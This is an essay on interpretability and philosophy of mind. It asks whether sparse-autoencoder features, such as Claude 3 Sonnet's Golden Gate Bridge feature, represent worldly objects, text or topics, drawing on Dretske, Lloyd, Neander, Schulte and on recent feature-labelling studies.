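# Do steering and cross-modal responses show that a network's features represent things in the world?

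## What a feature label says, and how far out its content could lie

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often name parts of them after things in the world. One unit in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures paired with captions, is called the Spider-Man neuron. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) identified a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024, and named it after the Golden Gate Bridge. Such a name doesn't establish what the part represents, though it is natural to read it as a claim about that. Claude 3 Sonnet has no contact with the bridge except through the text and images that people feed it, and researchers would give the same name to a pattern that merely tracked text about the bridge.

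Two findings seem to favour the more ambitious reading, that a feature represents something in the world. The first is cross-modal invariance, in which a single feature responds alike to photographs, drawings and written names. The second comes from clamping, which means holding a feature at a chosen level while the model runs. When the bridge feature was clamped far above its normal range, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Whether either finding shows that the feature represents the actual bridge is an instance of an older problem, which philosophers of mind have mostly discussed using toads and frogs as examples.

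### Tokens, activations and features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and revises that list in stages, called layers, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One of these tokens is added to the text, and the process repeats.

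An activation of ten thousand numbers is a point in a space of ten thousand dimensions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, supposes roughly this size for Claude 3 Sonnet; the true figure is a trade secret. Most neurons that Templeton and colleagues inspected fired in several unrelated contexts rather than tracking one recognisable thing. Their working hypothesis is that the recognisable items are directions in the space. Such a space has a huge number of directions almost at right angles to one another, so a network could use far more directions than it has units. The word "feature" covers both a direction, as in Claude, and a single unit, as in CLIP, when researchers treat it as one item that can be more or less active.

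To find the directions, researchers train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here each d is a direction, each f(x) is a non-negative number that measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for a sum close to x and penalises it for large f values, which drives most of them to zero. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The sum only approximates x, and it accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which applies the method to the open models Gemma, Qwen and Llama, notes that no analysis of features can cover the part the sum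 leaves out.

The autoencoder works on lists of numbers and has no access to the text behind them, so it doesn't name the features it finds. A person or another language model does that afterwards, by reading the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and writing a short description. *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, defines a feature as a numerical value and a concept as something researchers describe in natural language.

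### Vehicle, content and correctness

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that "feature" sometimes means a component of the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal state that has the causal effects the vehicle, and what it represents the content. The dispute is about content, and hardly anyone in it doubts that the vehicle exists. For example, researchers can measure and change the activation of the bridge feature, which is number 31,164,353 in the big dictionary.

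Machine learning researchers use "representation" loosely, for almost any internal encoding that a model can use. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that philosophers require more than a state that tracks something. One further requirement is a correctness condition, which specifies what would have to be true for the representation to be accurate. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau gives the example of the thought that Elvis Presley once visited Paris, which is true if Elvis did and false otherwise. Correctness conditions make the dispute over feature labels more concrete, because rival accounts of what a feature represents usually differ over when the feature would be in error.

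A feature may be more like a word than a sentence. Chalmers separates concepts, such as *Golden Gate Bridge*, from propositions, such as *the Golden Gate Bridge is large*. Only propositions are true or false, but a concept can still be misapplied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The content is *cat*, the target is the paper, and the error is the mismatch between them. Saying that a feature fires in error assumes that its firing also applies it to a target, normally the current input or whatever lies behind that input. This assumption is harmless for some candidate contents and contestable for others.

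### The chain from the bridge to the output

Suppose a visitor looks at the bridge and types a sentence about it, which somebody pastes into Claude. Software splits the sentence into tokens, the tokens produce an activation in which the bridge feature is strong, and the activation shapes what the model writes next. With a photograph, a camera and an array of pixels replace the visitor and the text. Links in these causal chains are proximal if they are close to the network and distal if they are far from it.

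The simplest account of content is what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory: a representation is about whatever reliably causes it. Garson notes in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that nobody accepts this theory, but it shows why content is hard to pin down. The bridge, the visitor's sentence and the tokens all cause the feature to fire, and the theory gives no reason to pick one of them as what the feature represents. This is called the distality problem, or the stopping problem. Restricting the theory to good conditions does not solve it, because even in perfect light a dog causes a representation only by way of an image on the retina. For people and animals, behaviour gives a clue. Someone who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, which suggests that they represent the chair rather than a pattern of light. A model whose only output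 is text gives no such easy clue.

More careful statistics do not obviously fix the causal approach either. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined eight theories on which content depends only on the probabilities that connect a state with its possible causes, along with 240 combinations of those theories. On one theory, a state means X if X is certain whenever the state occurs; on another, it means X if X makes the state more probable than any rival cause does. Some could pick out the right link in a causal chain and some could allow for error, but none could do both. This is hard partly because near causes "screen off" far ones, which means that once the near cause is given, the far cause makes no further difference to the probability of the state. In a language model the screening off is complete, because the exact tokens determine the activation regardless of what is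 actually in San Francisco.

The last link in the chain, between words and the things they refer to, is also unusually weak. People often write about things that are absent, past, possible, false or fictional, and Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, treats this as a serious hurdle for any causal account of what language models represent. A worm-shaped image on a toad's retina usually comes from something worm-shaped in front of the toad, whereas a sentence about meeting on the Golden Gate Bridge can come from a writer who has never seen California.

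The same problem arises with simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, which can recover the locations of places or the dates of events. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues that high accuracy alone cannot show whether a classifier is picking up a representation of the world or word associations from the training text. The argument does not extend to steering or other causal evidence, which is one reason to consider the clamping results separately.

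### Two problems that look like this one

The standard example of the distality problem is the toad. A cluster of cells in its midbrain, called T5(2), fires when a worm crawls past. The problem is to explain why this activity is about the worm and not about the worm-shaped pattern on the retina.

Other worm-shaped things can also fire the cells, which raises the disjunction problem of why the content is *worm* and not *worm or anything else that fires the cells*. The problem matters because if the content were the broader one, the toad could never make a mistake. Roche and Sober use time to distinguish this problem from the distality problem, in which the rival answers are earlier or later in one causal chain. In the disjunction problem, they are at the same point in the chain but differ in how much they include.

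Even if everyone agrees that the activity is about the worm, they can disagree about what it represents the worm as. The philosopher Karen Neander says it represents a small, elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis, while others say it represents something edible, or simply a worm. Garson calls this the vertical problem and insists that it is separate from distality, since everyone arguing about it already accepts that the content is something out in the world.

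The Golden Gate Bridge feature raises all three problems. It fires weakly for similar bridges, so the disjunction problem is whether its content includes them. The vertical problem is whether it represents the bridge as a piece of engineering or as a tourist sight. Solving these two problems would not settle the third, which is whether the content reaches beyond text. A feature that represented only strings would also have a disjunction problem, over whether "the Golden Gate" without "Bridge" counts.

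The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists four kinds of cause that a theory must exclude from the content of a thought about dogs. Each has a fairly close counterpart for the bridge feature. A fox in bad light corresponds to a replica of the bridge, and microelectrodes in the brain correspond to a researcher clamping the feature. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of dogs when none is around, much as a written mention of the bridge activates the feature. The links between the dog and the thought correspond to the tokens and pixels. The important difference is in the third case, because written mentions are the main case for a language model, while people are mainly prompted to think of dogs by seeing them and only secondarily by questions.

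### Candidate contents for the bridge feature

The feature might fire on both a novel in which two characters quarrel on the Golden Gate Bridge and an uncaptioned photograph of a scale replica of the bridge in a park. Whether either response is an error depends on the feature's content.

| What the feature represents | Firing on the novel | Firing on the replica |
|---|---|---|
| The strings read | Correct | Error |
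| The topic of the input | Correct | Unclear |
| The bridge itself, as present | Error | Error |
| The words about to be written | Correct if the model goes on to write about the bridge | Correct if the model goes on to write about the bridge |

On the token-level label in the top row, the feature represents that certain strings have just appeared in the input. Firing on an uncaptioned photograph would then be a mistake even if the photograph showed the real bridge, which is an awkward result. A defender could widen the content to "these strings or those pixel patterns", but that disjunction looks ad hoc.

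If the label names a topic, the feature's content is *this input is about the Golden Gate Bridge*, which can be true when no bridge is present. On ordinary text, this reading is hard to distinguish from the string reading, but they differ in some cases. A menu that lists a cocktail called the Golden Gate Bridge contains the strings but isn't about the bridge. A passage can also be about the bridge without naming it, for instance by describing the orange bridge at the mouth of San Francisco Bay. A picture of a replica is an unclear case, because the replica is itself a kind of depiction and the picture may or may not be about the original.

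On the worldly label, the feature represents the bridge itself. If its content is *the bridge is here*, then every firing on fiction is a mistake. That seems harsh, since a person reading the novel thinks of the bridge without supposing it is in the room. Someone who favours the worldly label will probably prefer to treat the feature as something like a name, which picks out the real bridge even in an invented story. A firing on its own is then neither true nor false, and errors appear only in what the model does with the feature, for instance if it gives the replica's location as San Francisco. This version is more plausible but harder to test, because on ordinary text it will mostly give the same results as the topic label.

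The last row is also a token-level label, but it describes the output. The feature would work as a forecast or an instruction, and it would be in error if the model then wrote about something else. It can be correct even when the model's statement is false. If the model looks at the replica and writes that this is the Golden Gate Bridge, the statement is wrong, but the feature is correct because the model did write about the bridge. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give reason to take this candidate seriously. One feature they describe fires mainly on sentences about business and finance, yet amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, its inputs and its effect on the output suggest something like trade wars and bidding wars. Across several models, descriptions based on a feature's inputs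 were better than output-based ones at predicting what would fire it, and generally worse at predicting how it would affect the output.

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits every row of the table. Templeton and colleagues' fuller description, "Descriptions of or references to the Golden Gate Bridge", sounds most like a topic label, though their headings shorten it to the name alone. They tested the description by having another model grade how well it matched the text on which the feature fired. We would expect a good match whether the feature represents strings, a topic or a bridge. A label may not even name something the model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature labelled for sycophancy, but as Chalmers points out, a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy, so the label might describe only a trait of the model.

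Three positions are open. On the first, the label names a thing in the world, and the feature represents the bridge. On the second, it names text, either the input or the output. A topic label lies between these two, since it describes the input as being about the bridge. On the third, deflationary view, the vehicles are real, but theorists assign their contents, partly to suit what they want to explain, so the choice between rows of the table is to some extent theirs. Philosophers call this kind of view content pragmatism. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubted that it was stable and thought that, when pressed, it would turn into an older position, such as the view that nothing really has content or the view that natural facts fix content after all.

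## The argument that many routes to one response fix a worldly content

Philosophers developed the main argument for worldly labels long before CLIP or Claude, to explain how an animal can represent something at a distance. They reasoned that if several different stimuli lead to the same inner response, the response can't be about any one of them, so it must be about their common source. The argument seems to apply to features that show cross-modal invariance, but its versions differ over what the routes to the response must be like.

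### Dretske's two routes

Most later work starts from *Misrepresentation*, a 1986 essay by the philosopher Fred Dretske. In his account, a state R indicates a condition C if C holds and, under suitable background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means indication cannot be mistaken, since R cannot indicate C when C is absent. Dretske therefore proposed that R represents C when R has the function of indicating C, which means roughly that natural selection or learning favoured R because it indicated C. Just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, a state can have the function of indicating C but fail to do so, and thereby misrepresent.

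But more than one description of a function may fit the facts. Dretske's example was a kind of ocean bacterium whose tiny internal magnets steer it down towards sediment with little oxygen, where it can survive. A bar magnet held nearby can draw the bacteria up to their death. This is misrepresentation if the internal magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Evolution favoured bacteria that found the sediment by following the field, so both descriptions are plausible. Dretske concluded, in a passage that Garson quotes, that there is "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level".

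Dretske thought that an organism with two ways of detecting the same thing would be different. Let F be the thing, S₁ and S₂ two stimuli that it produces, and R the inner state:

F → S₁ → R

F → S₂ → R

Either S₁ or S₂ alone can produce R. R can't be about either one, because there is equally good reason to say it is about the other. F is the only link that both chains share, so it is the only choice that isn't arbitrary. The two stimuli may come through different senses, as when an animal sees or hears a rattlesnake, or they may be different signs that reach it through one sense.

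Suppose R occurs only when a snake is near, and sight alone causes half of its occurrences while sound alone causes the other half. The probability of a snake given R is then one, but the probability of a snake-shaped image given R is only a half, and so is the probability of a rattling sound. Under the definition of indication, R therefore indicates the snake but neither stimulus.

Dretske saw the standard objection, which follows from the same arithmetic. Given R, the probability that either the image or the sound has occurred is one. R indicates that disjunction just as well as it indicates the snake, so perhaps its content is *snake-shaped image or rattling sound*. A second detector would not settle what the bacteria's state represents either. If they could also find the sediment by sensing dim light, their state might represent *magnetic north or reduced light*.

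Dretske replied that some animals can keep adding to the list. Garson gives the example of a kangaroo rat that already recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and then learns through conditioning that a certain smell goes with them. The smell now produces R as well, and other cues may later do the same. At any moment only a finite set of stimuli can produce R, but the set changes over the animal's life. If R's content stays the same throughout, it cannot be any finite list of stimuli, but it can be the snake.

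A critic may suggest that R's content changed, from *image or sound* before the rat learned about the smell to *image, sound or smell* afterwards. Garson concedes that Dretske's wording invites this response, since Dretske wrote as if R had both a changing content and a stable one, and then counted only the stable one. Garson replies that the list was never R's content. On theories of this kind, content depends on function, and the mechanism common to the species has the function of producing R in response to whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits, not to the particular ones on the list.

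This repair seems to me only a partial answer, because "whatever stimuli learning recruits" still describes stimuli rather than snakes.

To get from the stimuli to the snake, we have to assume that the rat recruits the stimuli because they occur with snakes. That assumption is reasonable for a rat, but it makes the argument depend largely on the link between each stimulus and the snake.

Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that the appeal to learning and to a stable meaning fails to secure even the possibility of misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if misrepresentation requires learning, innate perceptual systems can never misrepresent. Dretske seems to have taken this objection seriously. By 1988 he no longer treated conditioning as a general requirement for determinate content, though he still thought that content needs some form of learning if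 it is to explain behaviour.

### Lloyd's joint channels

Dan Lloyd tried to get the same result without learning, in a 1989 book called *Simple Minds*. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, sets out the theory and then attacks it. Lloyd held that an event r is a representation if it meets three conditions:

- **Multiple channels:** r depends on at least two earlier events that occur together.
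- **Convergence:** there are single events on which all of those earlier events depend. What r represents is whichever of these single events is most probable given r.
- **Uptake:** r can cause another representation or a noticeable piece of behaviour.

Lloyd illustrated the conditions with an imaginary device called Squint, which lives on a flat plane and has to move towards light to survive. Squint has two light detectors whose fields of view cross in a region O. Both feed a unit that sends the signal r only when both detectors fire at once, and r starts the motor that drives Squint forward. The detectors sometimes fire in the dark, but independently, so if each misfired one time in a hundred, they would misfire together only one time in ten thousand.

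Both detectors are set off by a single light in O, or by two separate lights, one in each detector's field but outside O. Lloyd excluded the pair as a content because it is two events rather than one natural event, and he also thought a pair would usually be less probable than a single light. On his theory, r therefore represents a light in O, and Squint is mistaken when two lights outside O set it moving.

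Lloyd's device needs both channels at once, whereas either of Dretske's routes is enough alone. With the same error rate of one in a hundred, a unit that fired when *either* detector fired would give a false alarm about two times in a hundred, so a second route of Dretske's kind need not make R more reliable. Its purpose in the argument is to remove the reason for choosing one stimulus over another.

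Aizawa first objects that a set of dominoes can meet all three conditions. One domino knocks over two others, and a fourth falls only if both do. The fourth starts a row whose last domino switches on a motor that moves the whole box. The fall of the fourth domino carries information about the first, but only in the way that worn tyres mean a car's wheels are out of line. If this is right, joint channels are not enough to make something a representation in the first place.

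Aizawa also finds that Lloyd's conditions conflict with his reason for having them. Lloyd valued multiple channels because they made Squint more reliable. But suppose Squint loses a detector, and a surgeon can either split the remaining channel into two noisier ones or turn it into one excellent channel. Lloyd's conditions favour the split, even though the single channel would be more reliable.

People who hear with only one ear pose a related problem, since they can follow a trumpet solo and presumably represent the trumpet. Lloyd could reply that the ear's many neurons are the channels. But Aizawa points out that these neurons converge on the vibrations of the eardrum, so the listener would represent the eardrum and not the trumpet.

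The most damaging objection to a worldly label is that Lloyd's rule, on which r represents the most probable event, favours the nearer content. When a lamp in O sets off the detectors, light must also travel from O to them, so Aizawa concludes that the travelling light is more probable given r than the lamp is. Even a tie would be a problem, because Lloyd accepted that ties make a representation ambiguous. Lloyd cannot dismiss the travelling light as an artificial event either, since it is a single event by his own standards. The rule can also pick the wrong content among candidates at the same distance. Given r, some physical object is more likely to be present than a bird is, so it is hard to see how anything could represent birds.

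Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, find the same bias towards near causes in more recent theories, which hold that a state represents whatever it statistically depends on most strongly. Their example is a group of cells in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. Activity in these cells normally depends more strongly on earlier activity in the visual system than on faces, so the theories imply that the cells represent other brain cells. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that content depends on function as well as statistics, which fits Roche and Sober's negative result about purely probabilistic theories. We expect the bias to be at least as strong for a language model, because its input completely determines its activations.

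### Constancy and its critics

Neander used function to decide between near and distant causes. On Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents C if the system that produces it has the function of producing it in response to C. This doesn't exclude near causes by itself, because a toad's visual system has the function of responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina as well as to worms. But natural selection favoured responding to the patterns as a means of responding to worms, not the other way round. Garson states this asymmetry in terms of information, since the retinal pattern carries information about the worm but the worm carries none about the pattern.

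Neander's solution doesn't need several routes, which makes it attractive for simple systems. The philosopher Peter Schulte objected that it can pick out too distant a cause as the content. In his imagined case, insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads snap only at red insects because they need potassium. Responding to red is a means of responding to potassium, so the toad's visual state would represent potassium. Neander held that such states represent visible surface properties and not hidden ones, and would have had to give up either that view or the solution. In a language model, whether responding to one thing is a means of responding to another would depend on what training selected for.

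In 2018 Schulte proposed an alternative based on perceptual constancy, the ability to track a stable property of an object while the stimulation it causes varies. For example, a white sheet of paper looks white both in daylight and in a dim room. Balthazar quotes Schulte's figures for the toad in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*. An object one centimetre high may cover 2 degrees of the toad's visual field when it is far away and 32 degrees when it is close, yet the same cells respond. Since the object is present on all the normal occasions and no single retinal pattern is, Schulte concluded that the toad's visual system has the function of responding to the object rather than to any particular pattern.

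Schulte added two conditions. The naturalness condition is that a state represents the least disjunctive of its normal causes. This excludes a long list of retinal patterns as the content. The immediacy condition is that if several equally natural causes remain, the state represents the nearest one. The toad in the potassium example therefore represents a red speck, not a potassium-rich snack.

Garson thinks Dretske's version is better, for three reasons. First, constancy is only one way for many stimuli to produce one response, and Schulte gives no argument for requiring it. Schulte could answer that the theory is only about perception, but Garson counts generality as a virtue. Second, Garson considers the naturalness condition ad hoc because it rules out disjunctions by stipulation, whereas Dretske pointed to a fact about animals that learn. Third, Garson argues that the immediacy condition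 addresses the vertical problem and not the distality problem, because the potassium example only concerns whether the toad represents the insect as red or as rich in potassium.

Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replied that these criticisms fail, and also disputed the Dretskean alternative. The disagreement matters for network features because the standard examples of constancy involve only one sense. A response to both photographs and words would be the right kind of evidence for distal content on Dretske's version, but not if only constancy could secure such content.

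Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, question whether variation in the stimulus should matter. They argue against Tyler Burge, who held that constancy is both necessary and sufficient for perceptual representation. A cube's image on the retina changes shape as we walk around it, while a sphere's does not, yet it would be odd to conclude that we represent cubes but not spheres. Adams and Maher admit that this example is not decisive, and a sphere's image does change in size as we approach. Their broader point is harder to answer. Shivering functions to indicate a drop in body temperature and can occur without one, but Burge does not count it as a representation. Adams and Maher see no reason why a more distant target would turn such a response into a representation.

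Balthazar accepts that perception represents distant things but argues that constancy doesn't explain why. Balthazar considers a deliberately simple visual system that treats as white whichever surface reflects the most light to the eye. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, while surface B is grey and reflects half. The amount of light that reaches the eye from each surface is its reflectance multiplied by the light falling on it.

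| Lighting | Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | Surface that looks white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A |
| Dim and even | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A |
| Uneven | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | B |

The amount of light from A halves between the first two rows, but A still looks white, so the system achieves constancy. It does this by responding to a relation in the incoming light, that one region is the brightest. This relation is as near to the eye as the amounts of light, and it is present every time the system correctly sees white. It is also present in the third row, where the system is wrong about the surface. Schulte argued that only the distant property is present on all the normal occasions. In this system a near property is also present on all of them, so constancy does not settle whether the content is near or distant.

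Immediacy can't help Schulte here, because it favours the nearer cause. Naturalness might help if being the brightest region is a less natural property than being white. Balthazar doubts this, because the chemistry of colour also depends on relations. Whether an electron absorbs light of a given energy depends on the gap between its energy level and a vacant higher one. Schulte could appeal instead to a surface's overall disposition to reflect light, but many different physical structures produce that disposition, so it may itself be disjunctive.

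Balthazar's argument is strongest within a single sense, where one relation in the stimulus can cover every case. It is much less clear what near property the sight and sound of a rattlesnake share, other than producing R. This gives Dretske's version an advantage over Schulte's and is one reason to take cross-modal responses more seriously than responses to many views of one object.

Balthazar also shows that Schulte's argument applies only if a species has used its capacity for constancy. If a species had always lived under one kind of light, a single type of stimulus would have been present throughout its evolution, so the argument would not apply, even if the animals could have coped with other kinds of light.

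### The argument for network features

For the bridge feature, F is the Golden Gate Bridge, S₁ is an array of pixels from a photograph, S₂ is a run of tokens that mentions the bridge, and R is activity in the feature. Either input can activate the feature without the other. By Dretske's reasoning, the feature is about the bridge, because it would be arbitrary to choose the pixels or the tokens instead.

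Lloyd's version fits poorly, because a photograph alone is enough to produce the response. Counting the many units in earlier layers as the joint channels brings back the problem of the one-eared listener, since those units all respond to the same tokens or pixels. Schulte's version is also a doubtful fit, because it covers only perceptual states, and reading a name is not clearly a case of perceiving what it names.

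Dretske's version of the argument applies to networks more easily, but the reply about learning applies only in part. A network can acquire new routes to a feature during training. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the set of inputs that activate the feature is also fixed, though it is enormous and includes many inputs the network has never received. A defender of the worldly label could follow Garson and say that training never had the function of linking the feature to that particular set, but this assumes that training gives features functions.

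A defender of the token-level label can borrow from Balthazar and look for a near property that all the effective inputs share. One always exists, because the earlier layers turn all of these inputs into activity in this feature. But if that property were the content, no ordinary input could make the feature fire in error, and the feature would lose the correctness condition that makes it a representation. The defender therefore needs a narrower description of the inputs, and it is not obvious what description would fit both photographs and sentences.

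The argument for the worldly label also assumes that each stimulus is a sign of F, which is easy to miss in the animal cases. Dretske described the intermediate conditions as ones that "tell" the organism that F is present. The sight of a rattlesnake and the sound of its rattle both do this, because a nearby snake normally causes them. Now suppose that someone's inner state R also occurs when they read the word "rattlesnake" in a crossword. The word is no sign of a snake. It shares with the sight and the sound only a connection to snakes, so the reasoning that identified F as what R represents would now identify a topic instead. The person may well have a concept of snakes, but this argument would not show that.

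Each route to the bridge feature must therefore be a sign that the bridge is there. Even a photograph meets this requirement only loosely, since it shows that the bridge was once in front of a camera, not that it is near the computer running the model. A written name meets it less well. The bridge is in some sense a common cause of the photographs and the name, since people would hardly write "Golden Gate Bridge" so often if nobody had built it. But a common cause in the distant past does not make the name a sign that the bridge is present. Whether written names are good enough signs for the argument to work depends on what the features respond to and on how the text that activates them relates to the bridge.

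## The argument that the labels should name text

If a written name is a poor sign that the bridge is there, one response is to say that the feature represents text rather than the bridge. In support of this view, a language model receives all its information about the world as tokens and is trained to predict tokens. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that a model's internal states can still be about things outside language, but the case against that claim is stronger than it may look.

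### Text in, text out

In a model that accepts only text, the activation of the bridge feature is a fixed function f of the string t that the model has read. For any level c, we can collect the strings that push the feature above it:

T = {t : f(t) > c}

T is the set of inputs on which the feature's activation exceeds the threshold c. Suppose someone traces an activation back to the Golden Gate Bridge, which a tourist visited and described. A defender of the textual label can accept this history and say that the visit led to the model receiving a member of T. Because the bridge affects the activation only through the tokens, this account also covers what would happen in other circumstances. For example, if an editor changed "Golden Gate" to "Brooklyn", the activation would presumably drop, even though the bridge was still standing. When a model also takes images, T includes arrays of pixels,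 and the same reasoning applies to all its inputs.

Bender and Koller made a similar point with a thought experiment that Williams retells. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. Its replies pass for English, but it has no way to connect the signals for "coconut" with coconuts.

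The other end of the chain is just as narrow, because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière put the worry, the models learn from text in order to produce more text. Pre-training, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

which is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The loss depends only on tokens, so a false sentence in the training text affects the weights in the same way as a true one. When the finished model runs, its last layer turns activations into one score per token. Whatever the bridge feature contributes to the model's behaviour has to appear in those scores, so we can restate any claim about what the feature does as a claim about the words it makes likely.

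Williams gives an example in which stating the facts and predicting text require different answers. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and, for a while, hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital but correctly predicts what people write, which is what pre-training rewards.

Defenders of text labels can explain some evidence that seems to favour labels that name things in the world. Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in three text-only models with a standard map of colours, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Williams points out that the match could be a side effect of how people use colour words. Their use of words such as "turquoise" and "navy" reflects how similar the colours are, so a model that captured only the usage would match the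 map too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models can share a similar internal geometry while responding to different properties of their input.

### Features that follow the text

For some features, a textual label is clearly right. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. One of these features fires on Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. Such text made up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens, but it accounted for 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature fired and 98 percent of those on which it fired strongly. The tokenizer often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and the feature then typically fires only on the second, which does not seem to stand for anything in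 the world.

The features for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols, are even more closely tied to tokens. One of them fires on single digits and predicts that the next token will not be a digit. This prediction makes sense only because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token.

Many of the other features track a token in a particular context. One dictionary contained more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different settings, and another contained a feature that predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". A feature for "the" in mathematical prose also fires on "special" and "this", which makes sense because a noun phrase containing a word like "denominator" often follows them. Bricken and colleagues note that every feature they found in the one-layer model can also be interpreted as an action that makes certain tokens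 more likely.

These examples probably overstate the case for textual labels. Bricken and colleagues chose the features for Arabic script and base64 partly because a computer can recognise such text from its characters, which it could not easily do for text about fantasy games. They also trained an autoencoder on a version of the model with shuffled weights and still found many features that respond to a single token. Some token-level features may therefore come from the text and the autoencoder rather than from anything the model learned.

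Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested how much the features depend on the autoencoder. A standard autoencoder has to reconstruct the activation at each token, so training rewards it for capturing spelling and formatting as well as meaning. Their example is a feature that is supposed to detect backtracking (revising a plan) but responds to the word "wait". It would miss a traveller who turns round at a blocked road and fire on a request to wait by the entrance.

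They trained five autoencoders, each with 65,536 features, on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model, using the same billion tokens. Two worked token by token, and the others averaged the activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Of these, Mean-Chunk reconstructed the average, while Cross-Chunk predicted the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which favoured whatever the two chunks shared.

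| Test | Token-level result | Chunk-level result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 1,000 random features that track a meaning or function | 17.2% | 34.8% (Mean-Chunk) |
| Correct passage ranked in the top five, with few shared words | 64.1% | 77.0% (Cross-Chunk) |
| Backtracking detected after removal of cue words | Under 5% | 66% (Mean-Chunk) |

In the first test, a language model judged ten passages on which a feature fired strongly. The feature passed if at least six of them shared a meaning or function and no surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. The instructions counted named entities as surface rules, so a feature that fired only on the words "Golden Gate Bridge" would have failed. A feature could also fail because the judge found no pattern at all, so we can't count the 83 percent of token-level features that failed as textual.

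The backtracking result needs more caution because the test was especially hard for the token-level features. Wang and colleagues had the passages rewritten without the words those features had responded to. On the original passages, one of the token-level autoencoders had the best overall detection rate for reasoning.

Even so, the results make it risky to infer that the model tracks little besides lexical features just because its dictionary is full of them. But they don't show that the features represent things in the world. In one retrieval example, Cross-Chunk connected two passages on volcanic activity that had no content words in common. The passages share a subject, which a topic label is enough to describe.

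### Labels written from the output

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at what triggers it, which leaves out the half of the textual argument that concerns prediction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of labelling features by their effects. In the first, they multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to compute token scores, and took the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. In the second, they clamped the feature while the model processed 32 random snippets of text, and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. In both cases, a language model turned the tokens into a short description.

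To check a description, they amplified the feature and, separately, two random ones, then asked a judge model which of the three sets of output matched the description. For one group of features in Gemma 2, the judge was right 56.5 percent of the time with descriptions from the matrix method and 49.2 percent with descriptions based on triggers, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

They also compared the matrix method's descriptions with trigger-based ones for 100 features. The two were similar in 41 percent of cases. In 23 percent, the output description was a more general version of the trigger-based one, and in another 23 percent they captured different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13 percent they were not clearly related. For instance, mentions of notable places, organisations and events triggered one feature, but it promoted words about self-reflection and purpose.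 In such cases, a defender of textual labels still has to choose whether the label should name the text the model has read or the text it is about to write.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, worked from the weights instead of example texts. An autoencoder stores two directions for each feature, one to detect the feature and one that it adds back when the feature is active. They compared the first with the model's input vocabulary to find which tokens should switch the feature on, and the second with the output vocabulary to find which tokens it should promote. They counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's own encoding, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. This standard is closer to what we have been calling token-level. By this measure, 24 percent of features in the smaller Gemma 2 model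 and 26 percent in the larger one promoted a coherent group of tokens, though the exact shares depend on the cutoffs they chose.

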